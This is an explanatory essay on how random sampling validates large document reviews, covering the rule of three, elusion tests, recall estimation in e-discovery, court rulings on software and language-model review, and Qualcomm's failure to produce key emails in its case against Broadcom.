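# Sampling-based assurance and rare critical items in vast records

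## What a random sample says about rare items

Sampling-based assurance means vouching for a large body of records after reading a small random sample of it. Lawyers rely on it in civil lawsuits, where each side must hand over the documents the other has properly requested and a company may hold millions of emails. Medical researchers use it when they screen long lists of studies for the few that bear on a treatment. AI companies use it to learn what happens in conversations that no employee will ever read. Reading every record would take too much labor. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) cites one legal review in which 225 attorneys each worked nearly 2,000 hours to get through 1.6 million documents. So people search with keywords, or with software that learns from human judgments which documents are likely to be relevant (lawyers call this technology-assisted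 review), and then read a random sample of what the search did not select.

Random sampling works well for measuring a rate, or for showing that a rate is low, but much less well when a single record can decide the matter. Suppose a search leaves a million emails unread, and the lawyers draw 2,400 of them at random and find nothing relevant. By the usual standards, the search has passed. If one of the million is the message in which an executive admits the defect, the chance that the lawyers drew it was about one in 417. Their clean result was almost as likely with that email among the million as without it.

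### The terms

A *record* is any unit that someone can read and judge, such as an email, a study's abstract or a conversation with a chatbot. A record is *relevant* if it is of the kind that the search is for. Relevance is broad in American lawsuits because, as Oard and Webber explain, the federal rules oblige a party to produce everything relevant to a request, whether or not it is significant to the case. *Critical items* are a much narrower class, limited to records whose discovery would change an outcome such as a verdict, a medical conclusion or a safety decision. Litigators use the term "hot documents" for those that could settle a case one way or the other.

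*Prevalence* is the share of records in a collection that are relevant. *Recall* is the share of relevant records that the search found, so a search that finds 8,000 of 10,000 relevant emails has a recall of 80%, regardless of how many irrelevant emails the collection contains. The *null set* is the records that the search set aside as not relevant and that nobody will read. Lawyers sample it to estimate what share is relevant, which they call an *elusion test*.

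Some check of this sort is necessary because searchers are poor judges of their own recall. Oard and Webber describe a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which lawyers in a real case searched until they were confident they had found 75% of the relevant documents. Based on a sample of the documents they had not retrieved, the study estimated that they had found around 20%.

In a simple *random sample*, every possible set of records of the chosen size is equally likely to be selected. The *sampling frame* is the set of records from which the reviewers can draw. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. That share is the *confidence level*, conventionally 95%. A 95% confidence level does not mean that a particular collection has a 95% probability of being free of critical items.

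### Three questions for one sample

A reviewer who has read a random sample of 2,400 records may want to know how common a certain kind of item is, whether its rate is below some limit, or whether the collection contains any at all. The sample gives much stronger evidence on some of these questions than on others.

To estimate how common something is, a sample must contain some examples of it. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, illustrate this with a survey of Canadians. If 48 people out of 2,400 believe that the earth is flat, the estimate is 2%, with a usable 95% interval of 1.48% to 2.65%, or 562,000 to 1,007,000 people in a population of 38 million. Now suppose the survey asks 2,400 people whether they received a cancer diagnosis that day. About 617 Canadians do on an average day, so in all likelihood nobody in the sample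 did. The interval then runs from zero to 0.15%, or 57,000 people, and its upper end is about ninety times the real number. Grossman and Cormack conclude that sampling yields no reasonable estimate for very small percentages.

They also explain why so many lawyers settle on a sample of about 2,400, which guarantees a margin of error of no more than two percentage points. Those are points of the whole population, so the margin is no help with an item that occurs in one record out of ten thousand. For rare items, the relative margin of error matters, which is the margin as a share of the estimate itself, and keeping it small takes far larger samples.

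Showing that a rate is below a limit is easier than estimating the rate. *Statistical Sampling Applied to Electronic Discovery* (Levine, 2015) borrows a method for this from factory quality control, called acceptance sampling. If the true rate were u, the lowest unacceptable rate, n draws would all miss with probability (1 − u)^n. The reviewer picks n large enough to push that probability under 5%, so a sample without hits is good evidence that the rate is below u. For a limit of 10%, 29 records are enough. For a limit of 1%, the reviewer needs 298 records from a collection of 100,000 and 277 from a collection of 2,000, so the size of the collection hardly matters. The 29-record test does produce false alarms. In Levine's example, a batch of 2,000 documents with an error rate of only 1%, which the reviewer might accept, fails the test about a quarter of the time.

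Whether a collection contains even one rare critical item depends on individual records, so the size of the collection matters a great deal.

### The chance of catching one

Let a collection hold N records, of which k are critical, and let the reviewers read n of them at random. The fraction they read is f = n/N. Any given critical record lands in the sample with probability f and stays out of it with probability 1 − f. All k of them stay out with a probability of about (1 − f)^k. The *detection probability*, the chance that the sample contains at least one, is therefore about

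1 − (1 − f)^k

This figure is approximate because reviewers do not put a record back after reading it, which makes the exact value very slightly higher. For a single critical record, the probability that the sample contains it is exactly f.

The table works this out for a collection of one million records.

| Critical records in the million | Chance that a sample of 2,400 contains at least one | Share of the collection to read for a 95% chance |
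|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 95% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 26% |
| 100 | 21% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.3% |

Sampling requires little reading at the bottom of the table, but at the top it is no longer sampling in any useful sense, because being 95% sure of drawing one particular record requires reading 95% of the records. A sample ten times as large, 24,000 records, would raise the chance of drawing that record from 0.24% to 2.4%.

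Levine reaches nearly the same result by counting draws instead of critical records. The chance of at least one hit in n draws is 1 − (1 − u)^n, where u is now the prevalence, k/N. For rare items, both formulas come to about 1 − e^(−m), where m = nk/N is the average number of critical records the sample would contain. Calculating m is therefore a quick way to test any proposed sample, since the detection probability is roughly m when m is far below one and about 95% when m is three.

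### No hits, and the rule of three

The same three appears when we reason from a clean sample back to the rate. If none of n patients suffered a certain complication, then with 95% confidence the risk is at most about 3/n. Surgeons know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and urged their fellow surgeons to learn it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

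If each patient's risk of an event is p, the chance that none of n patients has the event is (1 − p)^n. The largest risk compatible with a sample with no events, allowing a 5% chance of error, is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this approximation for n above 30, though even at n = 20 it gives 15%, compared with an exact value of 14%.

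They applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the number of patients in the series. They wrote that calling such an operation the method of choice on the basis of one series was premature or even irresponsible.

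Some sources give an upper limit of about 3.7/n, rather than 3/n, for a sample with no relevant items. The rule of three puts the whole 5% of error on the upper side of the interval, while many statistical calculators split it between the two ends. Grossman and Cormack therefore report a limit of 0.23% for 1,600 excluded documents with no relevant one among them, where the rule of three would give 0.19%.

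### A billion conversations a day

A hypothetical chat service handles a billion conversations a day. One in 100 million is catastrophic, for example because a user gets working instructions for a weapon, so there are ten catastrophic conversations a day. The company reads a random million conversations each day, which would take about 2,100 full-time people at a minute per conversation.

The readers sample 0.001 of the conversations, so the chance that they miss all ten catastrophic ones is 0.999^10, or 99%. On a typical day they find nothing. By the rule of three, they can then conclude that the rate is at most 3 in a million, which is 3,000 of the day's billion conversations. They would usually have reported the same result if there had been no catastrophes at all, and often if there had been several hundred a day.

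Sampling a new million conversations every day helps a little, but the company would still need about 300 days for a 95% chance of seeing its first case, and some 3,000 cases will have happened by then. Finding a case early would also give a poor estimate. One catastrophic conversation in a sample of a million implies 1,000 a day, which is 100 times the true number.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a conservative upper limit, such as the figure of 3,000 here, can backfire when it is used in a further prediction or decision. A company that plans for 3,000 catastrophes of one kind, when there are ten, may neglect another kind that is more frequent. The paper recommends a Bayesian calculation, which combines the sample with a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was beforehand. It also cautions that priors meant to be neutral can disagree. In this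 case, a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an expected 1,000 catastrophes a day after the clean sample, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 500. Both are far from ten because a million clean conversations carry too little information to outweigh the prior, so real knowledge about the rate has to come from outside the sample.

### What every such figure assumes

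These calculations account for sampling error. They hold only if the sampling frame is complete, the draw is random, and the person reading the records recognises a critical item on seeing it. If any of these conditions fails, a larger sample does not fix the problem.

Frames are often incomplete for ordinary reasons. Lawyers decide at the outset whose mailboxes to collect and for which dates, and no sample of any size can include a message on a phone that nobody copied. A frame can also leave out records that people have already handled. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by the e-discovery analyst Douglas Forrest, describes a June 2026 study in which the law firm Redgrave measured one document review in two ways. A sample of the documents that the software had discarded contained nothing relevant, which implied a recall of 100%. An expert who read a random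 sample of the entire collection, without knowing how the review had treated each document, found a recall of 64%. The missing documents were not among the software's discards, so a sample of those discards could not include them. Contract reviewers had opened them and wrongly marked them as not relevant.

A sample can fail to be random even when nobody meant to bias it. Levine gives the examples of a pollster who telephones only landlines and a reviewer who reads only the earliest documents. A random sample can also mislead if it is used badly. Many review teams check their sample after each batch of work and stop the first time the estimated recall reaches the target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, prove that true recall then falls short of the target on average, because a team may stop when chance has pushed the estimate above the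 true recall. In their simplest case, with a target of 50% and ten relevant documents in the sample, the formula gives an average true recall of about 45%.

The limit also depends on how reliably readers recognise critical items. Grossman and Cormack put typical agreement between two competent reviewers on which documents are relevant at about 70%. If the chat company's readers recognised only 70% of the catastrophic conversations they read, the limit of 3,000 a day would rise to about 4,300. Critical items may well be harder to recognise than relevant ones, because their importance can depend on facts the reader does not have. In a 2008 research exercise on legal search, some assessors found it easy to separate highly relevant documents from relevant ones, and others found it hard.

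### Recall gives every record the same weight

Most reviews report recall, the proportion of relevant documents that a search finds. Even with a perfect frame, draw and reader, recall would not show how important the missed documents are. If a search finds 9,000 of 10,000 relevant documents, its recall is 90% whether the 1,000 it missed are all duplicates and meeting invitations or include the email that would have decided the trial. The stopping rules that Lewis and colleagues put in place of the faulty habit give a valid guarantee, but only about this proportion.

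Specialists in legal search recognize that the importance of missed documents matters as well as their number. Oard and Webber write that "high recall could be insufficient if crucial items were missed", and that low recall would be less worrying if the search had produced all the important documents. Grossman and Cormack treat a small number of missed documents as a sign that a review may be complete, depending on how novel and important those documents are. A sample can help with that judgment only if it contains some of the missed documents, because somebody has to read them to assess their novelty and importance.

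Important documents may be easier to find than the rest, in which case recall would understate how well a search had done. Some evidence for this comes from the same 2008 exercise, in which lawyers' keyword queries typically found a somewhat larger share of the highly relevant documents than of all relevant ones. Oard and Webber suggest this may be because the lawyers could better anticipate the wording of documents central to the case. But a lawyer still can't tell from that larger share whether the search found one particular email.

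## How the Broiler Chicken antitrust litigation checked its document review

Lawyers can work with this uncertainty because the law does not require them to find every relevant email. In discovery, the exchange of documents before a civil trial, each side searches its own files, and the other side never sees what the search left behind. If the other side suspects that too much is missing, a judge has to decide whether the search was good enough. The best-known rules for measuring the quality of a search come from the Broiler Chicken antitrust litigation, a lawsuit over the price of chicken.

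### What the law requires

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, sets out the two federal rules that matter most. Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and "proportional to the needs of the case". A court judges proportionality by the importance of the issues, the money in dispute, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, the importance of the discovery to resolving the issues, and whether the burden of the discovery outweighs its likely benefit. Rule 26(g) requires a signature on every response to certify that it is reasonable in light of similar considerations.

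Neither rule sets a minimum recall. In a 2014 case between the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the bank HSBC, a federal court in New York wrote that "no one could or should expect perfection from this process", though it did expect diligence and good faith. Courts also tend to let the party that holds the files choose how to search them, since it knows them best. The other side therefore has little way to judge the search except through a check at the end.

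### How the software decides what people read

A federal court first approved technology-assisted review in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. In the older form of the method, lawyers mark each document in a training set as relevant or not, and the software learns which features of the text predict relevance. The lawyers then test its predictions against a separate set that they have also marked. Once the predictions are accurate enough, the software scores the whole collection, and people read only the documents that score above a cut-off.

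In the newer form, continuous active learning, the software learns from each judgment reviewers make during the review, without a separate training stage. It keeps moving the documents most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. The reviewers stop when the queue yields few relevant documents.

Such a review divides the documents into those that people marked as relevant, those that people read and rejected, and a null set that nobody read. Both the rejected documents and the null set can contain relevant documents that the review missed.

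### The 2018 protocol

In the Broiler Chicken case, which began in 2016, buyers accused the large American chicken producers of conspiring to raise prices. Maura Grossman, of Grossman and Cormack, served as special master, an expert whom the court appoints to manage part of a case. She wrote the search rules that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois issued in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). The rules apply once a party believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents it must hand over.

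The party first draws 500 documents at random from those it has identified as relevant, 500 from those that a person rejected, and 2,000 from those that the software excluded from human review. If people read every document without such software, the party still draws 500 relevant documents but takes the other 2,500 from those that people rejected. The sample is 3,000 documents either way, so manual review has to pass the same kind of test as software.

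The party then mixes the 3,000 documents together and gives them to an expert, normally a lawyer who knows the case and the document requests. The expert must not know which group a document came from or how anyone judged it before, because a reader who knows that others have rejected a whole pile may be too quick to reject it again.

After the second reading, the party gives its opponent and the special master a table listing each document's group and the expert's judgment. It also hands over any relevant, unprivileged documents in the sample that it had not already produced, but it does not have to hand over the irrelevant ones. Lawyers already disagreed about how much of a validation sample to disclose, and Weiner and Backhouse (2019) connect the attention the protocol received to that dispute.

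Recall follows from three estimates:

- relevant documents found = size of the relevant group × relevant documents in its sample ÷ 500
- relevant documents wrongly rejected = size of the rejected group × relevant documents in its sample ÷ 500
- relevant documents never read = size of the unread group × relevant documents in its sample ÷ 2,000

Estimated recall is the first figure divided by the sum of all three. Forrest's article for ACEDS applies the same sample sizes to an invented collection of five million documents.

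| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

The collection holds an estimated 605,000 relevant documents, and the review found 225,000 of them, so its recall is 37%.

Under the protocol, a recall estimate of around 70% to 80% is "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of" an adequate review, so a review does not automatically pass or fail on this figure. Even a careful review will score below 100% when a second person rereads the documents, because competent reviewers often disagree about relevance.

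The decision also depends on the "novelty and materiality" of the missed documents in the sample. If the rejected and unread groups still seem to contain a substantial number of relevant documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the party continues the review and validates it again. If the sides cannot agree, the special master decides, and either side can then go to the judge.

The novelty clause is the part of the protocol that comes closest to checking for critical documents. It works well if important documents are common among the missed ones, which researchers have tested by experiment, but it does little to find a rare one. In Forrest's example, a critical document among the four million unread has a one in 2,000 chance of reaching the expert. If a reviewer read it and wrongly rejected it, the chance is one in 1,500.

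### The elusion test

Many parties use a simpler check, the elusion test, and sample only the null set. They multiply the share of relevant documents in the sample by the size of the null set to estimate how many they missed. Recall is then the number of relevant documents they found divided by the total of those found and missed.

In a hypothetical case, a company has 1,000,000 documents. Its lawyers read the 200,000 that the software ranks highest and find 90,000 relevant. They then draw a random sample of 2,400 from the 800,000 unread documents, and 24 are relevant. The elusion rate is 1%, which implies 8,000 missed documents. Estimated recall is 90,000 ÷ 98,000, or about 92%. Sampling error in the elusion rate alone gives recall a 95% interval of roughly 88% to 95%, well above the range in the Broiler Chicken protocol.

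If five critical documents are among the 800,000, the lawyers will probably never know. They read 0.3% of the null set, so the chance that their sample contained any of the five is 1 − 0.997^5, or about 1.5%. They would have to read about 45% of the null set to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which is about 360,000 more documents, nearly twice as many as they read in the review itself. The 24 relevant documents in their sample give them a fair idea of typical missed documents, but not of the five critical ones, which are atypical.

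### Low elusion with low recall

The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Some lawyers take a 1% elusion rate to mean 99% recall, which Ahmadia and colleagues call a common error. The null set is usually far larger than the set of relevant documents, so even a low elusion rate can mean that the search missed many of them. In one of their examples, 5% of a 900,000-document null set is relevant, so the search missed 45,000 of 100,000 relevant documents and recall is only 55%.

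The problem is worst when prevalence is low. Lilith Bat-Leah, an e-discovery specialist, shows this in ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* by comparing two reviews. Each leaves 100,000 documents unread, samples 383 of them and finds five relevant. In both, the 95% interval for the elusion rate is about 0.4% to 3%, or 400 to 3,000 missed documents. Recall is between 91% and 99% if the review found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if it found only 4,000.

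Bat-Leah proposes working backwards from the recall the parties want. A party that has found 4,000 relevant documents can claim at least 75% recall if it missed at most 1,333, which is 1.33% of the null set. Finding no more than seven relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 from that set is enough to show this, provided the reviewers judge every document correctly.

A larger sample can still leave recall uncertain. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. Reviewers sample 1,500 of the documents classified as not relevant and find that ten are relevant. Estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. The interval should be even wider, because it is calculated as if the total of 10,000 were known, when that total is an estimate from an earlier sample.

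### Mistakes outside the null set

An elusion test also treats every judgment by the original reviewers as correct. Marking irrelevant documents as relevant inflates the number found, and rejecting relevant documents leaves them out of the calculation. Both mistakes raise the recall estimate.

In Forrest's example, an elusion test would have compared the 250,000 documents marked relevant with the 80,000 relevant documents estimated to be in the null set, for a recall of 76%. The three samples together gave 37%. Most of the difference comes from the 300,000 relevant documents that people had read and rejected. Forrest suggests this could happen in practice if lawyers change the instructions halfway through, new reviewers replace experienced ones, or someone adds a batch of documents unlike those the instructions were written for.

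Forrest's figures are invented and assume a high error rate among the rejected documents, but real reviews have shown large gaps too. Besides the Redgrave study (100% and 64%), he cites a 2024 comparison by Grossman and four colleagues, based on a review of 169,000 documents. He lists five results in which the elusion method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. In one, it gave 91% where the fuller method gave 55%. Neither Forrest nor Grossman is neutral, since he has advised plaintiffs in several large cases and she wrote the protocol that did better. Still, the arithmetic makes the elusion method overstate recall, by an amount that depends on the review.

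### How uncertain a recall estimate is

Estimated recall is a ratio of two estimates, and small samples can make it too high. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives the example of a search that retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 others, which remain in a null set of 100,000 unretrieved documents. True recall is 25%, but if reviewers sample 100 documents from the retrieved set and 100 from the null set, their estimates average 31%. The null set sample contains only about three relevant documents on average, and the recall estimate rises sharply when it happens to contain one or none. About one sample in twenty contains none, which puts estimated recall at 100%. Webber notes that this gives a party checking its own search a perverse incentive to sample less, because a smaller sample is more likely to produce a perfect score.

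The usual confidence interval assumes that errors follow a symmetrical bell curve. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, 95% confidence intervals of this kind contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average. For one team in a 2009 research exercise, the method gave an upper limit of 107% on recall, even though the team was known to have missed relevant documents.

Webber recommends a Bayesian method. It starts with a weak prior for the number of relevant documents in the retrieved set and another for the null set, and updates each with its own sample. A computer then draws 40,000 pairs of plausible totals, one for each set, and calculates the recall for each pair. The interval is the middle 95% of these recall values.

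In the simulations, these intervals contained the true recall about 95% of the time, even when relevant documents were very rare or the sample was a large part of the collection. They were often wide, averaging 28 percentage points for legal searches. The team with the impossible upper limit had an estimated recall of 78%, and its new interval ran from 45% to 93%.

A party can narrow the interval by drawing more of its sample from the null set. Webber found that taking about 20% of the sample from retrieved documents and 80% from unretrieved ones worked reasonably well in the cases he tried.

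### Accepting a review only if the sample is clean

Estimating recall precisely takes a lot of reading when relevant documents are rare. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* describes the direct method, in which reviewers gather a random sample of about 400 relevant documents from the whole collection and count how many the search had found. If it had found 300, recall is 75%, give or take about five percentage points. Finding 400 relevant documents requires reading about 400/ρ documents, where ρ is the prevalence of relevant documents, so reviewers would read about 4,000 at a prevalence of 10% and 40,000 at 1%.

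Accept-on-zero testing is a shortcut. Reviewers sample the null set and approve the review only if they find nothing relevant. To choose the sample size, they first decide on the lowest recall they could accept, Rmin. If recall were exactly that low, the missed documents would be a share ρ(1 − Rmin) of the collection. When prevalence is low, the null set is nearly the whole collection, so this is also roughly the elusion rate. The chance that a sample of n documents contains no relevant ones is then

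(1 − ρ(1 − Rmin))^n

If this chance is set at 2.5%, the sample size n is about 3.7 ÷ (ρ(1 − Rmin)), where ρ is the prevalence and Rmin is the minimum recall. With a minimum recall of 70%, n is about 12/ρ. At a prevalence of 1%, the reviewers would read about 1,200 documents instead of 40,000.

The drawback is that most good reviews fail this test. By Dimm's formula, a review with 80% recall passes only about 9% of the time, and one with 90% recall about 29% of the time. A review needs recall above 94% to be more likely to pass than fail. The review in the worked example, with 92% recall, would fail more than 60% of the time. The party cannot keep drawing new samples until one passes, because repeated testing would let bad reviews pass too. Calling a single borderline document irrelevant can also turn a failure into a pass.

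Dimm instead proposes testing in stages. Reviewers sample the whole collection until they have 25 relevant documents. They approve the search if it had found at least 24 of them, reject it if it had found 14 or fewer, and otherwise continue to 50, then 100, 200 and finally 400. He sets the limits at each stage so that the overall risk of a wrong decision is at most 2.5% when true recall is below 70% or above 80%. Testing a search with 90% recall takes about 50 relevant documents on average, an eighth of the usual effort.

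None of these samples has to grow with the collection, so in a large collection they are weak evidence about any single document. In a collection of one million documents with a prevalence of 1%, the accept-on-zero sample has about a 0.1% chance of containing a particular unread document. The direct method's sample of 40,000 documents has a 4% chance. In a collection of ten million, both chances are a tenth as large.

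### The case for sampling, and the case against

Defenders of these tests usually begin with proportionality. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2012 RAND survey in which review accounted for about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents, and a Kansas case in which handling about 322,500 documents cost about $792,000 in total, or $2.45 a document. At that rate, the 360,000 extra documents in the worked example would cost about $880,000. The lawyers would have to spend it without knowing whether the null set contained five critical documents or none. No reasonable reading of Rule 26 would require that in a dispute over a modest sum.

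The defenders also point out that human reviewers miss relevant documents even when they read the whole collection. Grossman and Cormack cite three studies in which reviewers found, on average, 59%, 50% and 52% of the relevant documents. Courts accepted manual review for decades and rarely asked for any measurement of it. A software-assisted review with a measured recall of 75% is an improvement on that, even if the measurement is rough. Ahmadia and colleagues add that when relevant documents are rare, a wide confidence interval is a result of the collection and doesn't indicate a careless check. They suggest that the parties set recall targets according to the stakes, with a higher target for a major patent case than for a routine employment dispute. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, but the point about manual review does not depend on their work.

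Critics complain that a recall figure often covers less than it seems to. The Broiler Chicken protocol defines the collection as the documents left after keyword searches and other culling, and assumes that this collection is complete. The order allowed the parties to run keyword searches before using the review software, although the requesting side could name a limited number of people whose email it wanted exempted. If the keywords keep half of the relevant documents and the later review finds 80% of those, the party has found 40% of the relevant documents it started with.

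Grossman and Cormack make the same calculation for a search in which keywords, software and human reviewers each achieve 70% recall, and get a combined recall of 34%. They criticize a court in a 2013 case over Biomet hip implants for concluding that a review had missed a "comparatively modest number" of documents. The keyword search alone had a recall of about 60%, and the later stages could only lower that.

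The argument from proportionality also has a gap. One Rule 26 factor is how important the discovery is to resolving the dispute, and recall does not measure importance. The comparison with manual review has the same weakness. It shows that software can miss fewer relevant documents than people do, which is a good reason to use it, but it does not show that the missed documents matter less.

The software ranks documents by how closely they resemble those that reviewers have already marked as relevant. The important ones should therefore come up early and the leftovers should be marginal, and the court in *Da Silva Moore* expected to see that kind of drop-off before it would let a review stop. Ahmadia and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a continuous review can miss relevant documents that the software scores poorly throughout, and they advise sampling the lower ranks along the way. A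 short message in guarded language could easily be one of these documents, and a sample of the lower ranks is no more likely to contain it than any other random sample of the same documents.

### Courts in 2025 and 2026

Several recent decisions have moved toward the fuller check. In the insulin pricing litigation in New Jersey, the defendant Express Scripts wanted to validate its review with only an elusion sample. The parties also disputed the stopping rule, the recall target and the disclosure of validation documents, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh wrote that she was reluctant to impose the other side's metrics on a party searching its own files, but she found that Express Scripts' proposal risked "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations" and ordered the company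 to follow the Broiler Chicken protocol. According to Forrest, the court handling the passenger assault cases against Uber had already required the same three samples.

eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal judge in Washington sided with the plaintiffs on validation and on transparency about the software, in a case about the administration of class action settlements. The same month, a California magistrate judge ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission 300 random documents that Uber had marked as not relevant when training its software, but refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). A random sample of such documents can expose mistaken human judgments, which an elusion test cannot.

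The same question arises when large language models review documents, because the model may decide what is relevant with no person reading most of them. Lawyers write a description of what counts as relevant, and the model applies it to each document. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in California on June 30, 2026, LinkedIn used a Relativity product of this kind on 204,444 documents that LinkedIn had first filtered with keywords. The model made the final relevance decisions, and people checked samples from each category, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*.

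The plaintiffs asked for the validation results, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused, holding that the number of documents did not by itself justify the request (eDiscovery Today, *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied*, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called the decision a resounding win for the defense. Beeler treated the model as another form of technology-assisted review, so LinkedIn did not have to disclose its estimated elusion or error rates. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs would first have had to show a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's production.

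Schulte and the insulin decision conflict less than they may seem to, because the parties in New Jersey were still arguing over the validation plan, while LinkedIn and the plaintiffs already had a protocol that said what each side must disclose. The decision also does not bind other courts. DLA Piper (2026) places it in the line of cases beginning with *Da Silva Moore*, which lets courts accept newer review technology if the process behind it is reasonable, transparent and proportionate. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* lists testing, prompts and the model's written output among the questions that Schulte leaves open. Other parties have settled such matters in advance. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) mentions a negotiated protocol in *James v. Cerebras Systems* that treats language model review as a separate category.

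Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing a language model on a random sample of about 1,000 documents before running it on the whole collection, and validating again at the end. A change to the instructions, the model or the collection may call for a new test. They consider 1,000 documents enough only if relevant ones are reasonably common. At a prevalence of 2%, the sample would contain about 20 relevant documents, and if the model had found 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 56% to 94%. They also suggest that validators first read the documents without seeing the model's answers, then look at those answers, reconsider any disagreements and log every change. This can correct mistakes, but it also lets a tired validator defer to the model.

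Language models remove one weakness of the elusion test. If the model makes every decision, people don't read and reject a separate group of documents, so a sample of the model's rejections is drawn from everything the review itself discarded. The sample still leaves out documents that the keywords removed earlier.

The New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) argues that sampling and validation, rather than the tool itself, made LinkedIn's review defensible. The plaintiffs could not see the sampling results, and to get them they would have needed to find a specific gap themselves. Forrest expects AI to make it easier for the receiving side to find such gaps. It could look for emails that mention a missing attachment, weeks in which a key employee seems to have written nothing, or documents that a third party produced and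 the defendant did not. Such clues can lead to a missing document even when it is the only one of its kind.

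## Two lawsuits that turned on a few emails

A clue of this kind helped expose missing emails in *Qualcomm v. Broadcom*, a patent case from the 2000s. A few years later, in *Oracle v. Google*, Google accidentally gave its opponent eight drafts of an email it meant to withhold. Nobody had certified either search with an elusion test, but the court records contain enough detail to estimate what such a test would have found.

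### Qualcomm's unsearched mailboxes

Qualcomm, which designs mobile phone chips, sued its rival Broadcom in October 2005 for infringing two patents. Broadcom's products followed H.264, a video compression standard that an industry group called the Joint Video Team (JVT) had published in May 2003. Companies that helped write the standard had to disclose any patents it might need and license them free or on reasonable terms. Qualcomm therefore had a case only if it took no part in the group's work until the standard was complete, and it insisted that it had not.

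Broadcom asked Qualcomm for all its documents about Qualcomm's participation in the JVT. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion for Sanctions* (2008), Broadcom had only one document suggesting that Qualcomm had participated in 2002. It listed the addresses on a JVT mailing list called avc_ce, including that of Viji Raveendran, a Qualcomm engineer.

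In January 2007, Adam Bier, a junior lawyer for Qualcomm, was preparing Raveendran to testify when he found a 2002 email welcoming her to the avc_ce list. A few days later, a search of her laptop for "avc_ce" turned up 21 emails that Qualcomm had never produced. The trial team decided that Broadcom had not asked for them and withheld them. Four days after that, another Qualcomm lawyer told the judge there was "no evidence that any email was actually sent to this list". Then Broadcom's lawyer asked Raveendran on cross-examination whether she had received emails from the list, and she admitted that she had. Qualcomm handed over the 21 emails during the lunch break.

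The jury found for Broadcom two days later. Qualcomm resisted a wider search for several weeks, then agreed to search the email of five trial witnesses for "JVT", "avc_ce" and "H.264". By the end of June it had searched the email of 21 employees and found more than 46,000 documents (over 300,000 pages) that Broadcom had requested but never received.

Before the trial, Qualcomm had not searched the computers of Raveendran or of Christine Irvine and Scott Ludwin, the two employees it had chosen to testify about the JVT on its behalf. It also could not show that it had looked anywhere for JVT, avc_ce or H.264 records from before September 2003.

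*Order Declining to Impose Sanctions Against the Responding Attorneys* (US District Court for the Southern District of California, 2010) explains how the witnesses' files were left out. Kevin Leung, one of Qualcomm's outside lawyers, had asked for them. The company's paralegals replied that the files probably duplicated material in the databases Qualcomm was already searching. Leung then told the trial team that anything relevant in them "would be cumulative of documents otherwise collected and produced". He had not looked at any of the witnesses' files and did not know what the databases contained, but apparently nobody objected.

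A small sample could have tested that assumption. Raveendran had sent or received almost a hundred JVT emails and meeting reports in 2002. If her mailbox held 10,000 emails, a random sample of 300 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Searching the mailbox for "JVT" would have been quicker.

### What the emails showed, and what the court did

The 21 emails were fairly weak evidence by themselves. They were group messages about the standard, and none named Raveendran as author or recipient. The later documents were much more damaging. The *Order on Remedy for Finding of Waiver* (2007), from the US District Court for the Southern District of California, quotes a consultant's report on a JVT meeting he had attended for Qualcomm in Geneva in early 2002. In April 2002 an engineer wrote, "We have been attending these standard body meetings for a while now", and added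 that he and four colleagues took turns. A month earlier, another engineer had asked whether Qualcomm should extend its patents to cover more of the techniques under discussion, and had recommended going to every JVT meeting for the time being.

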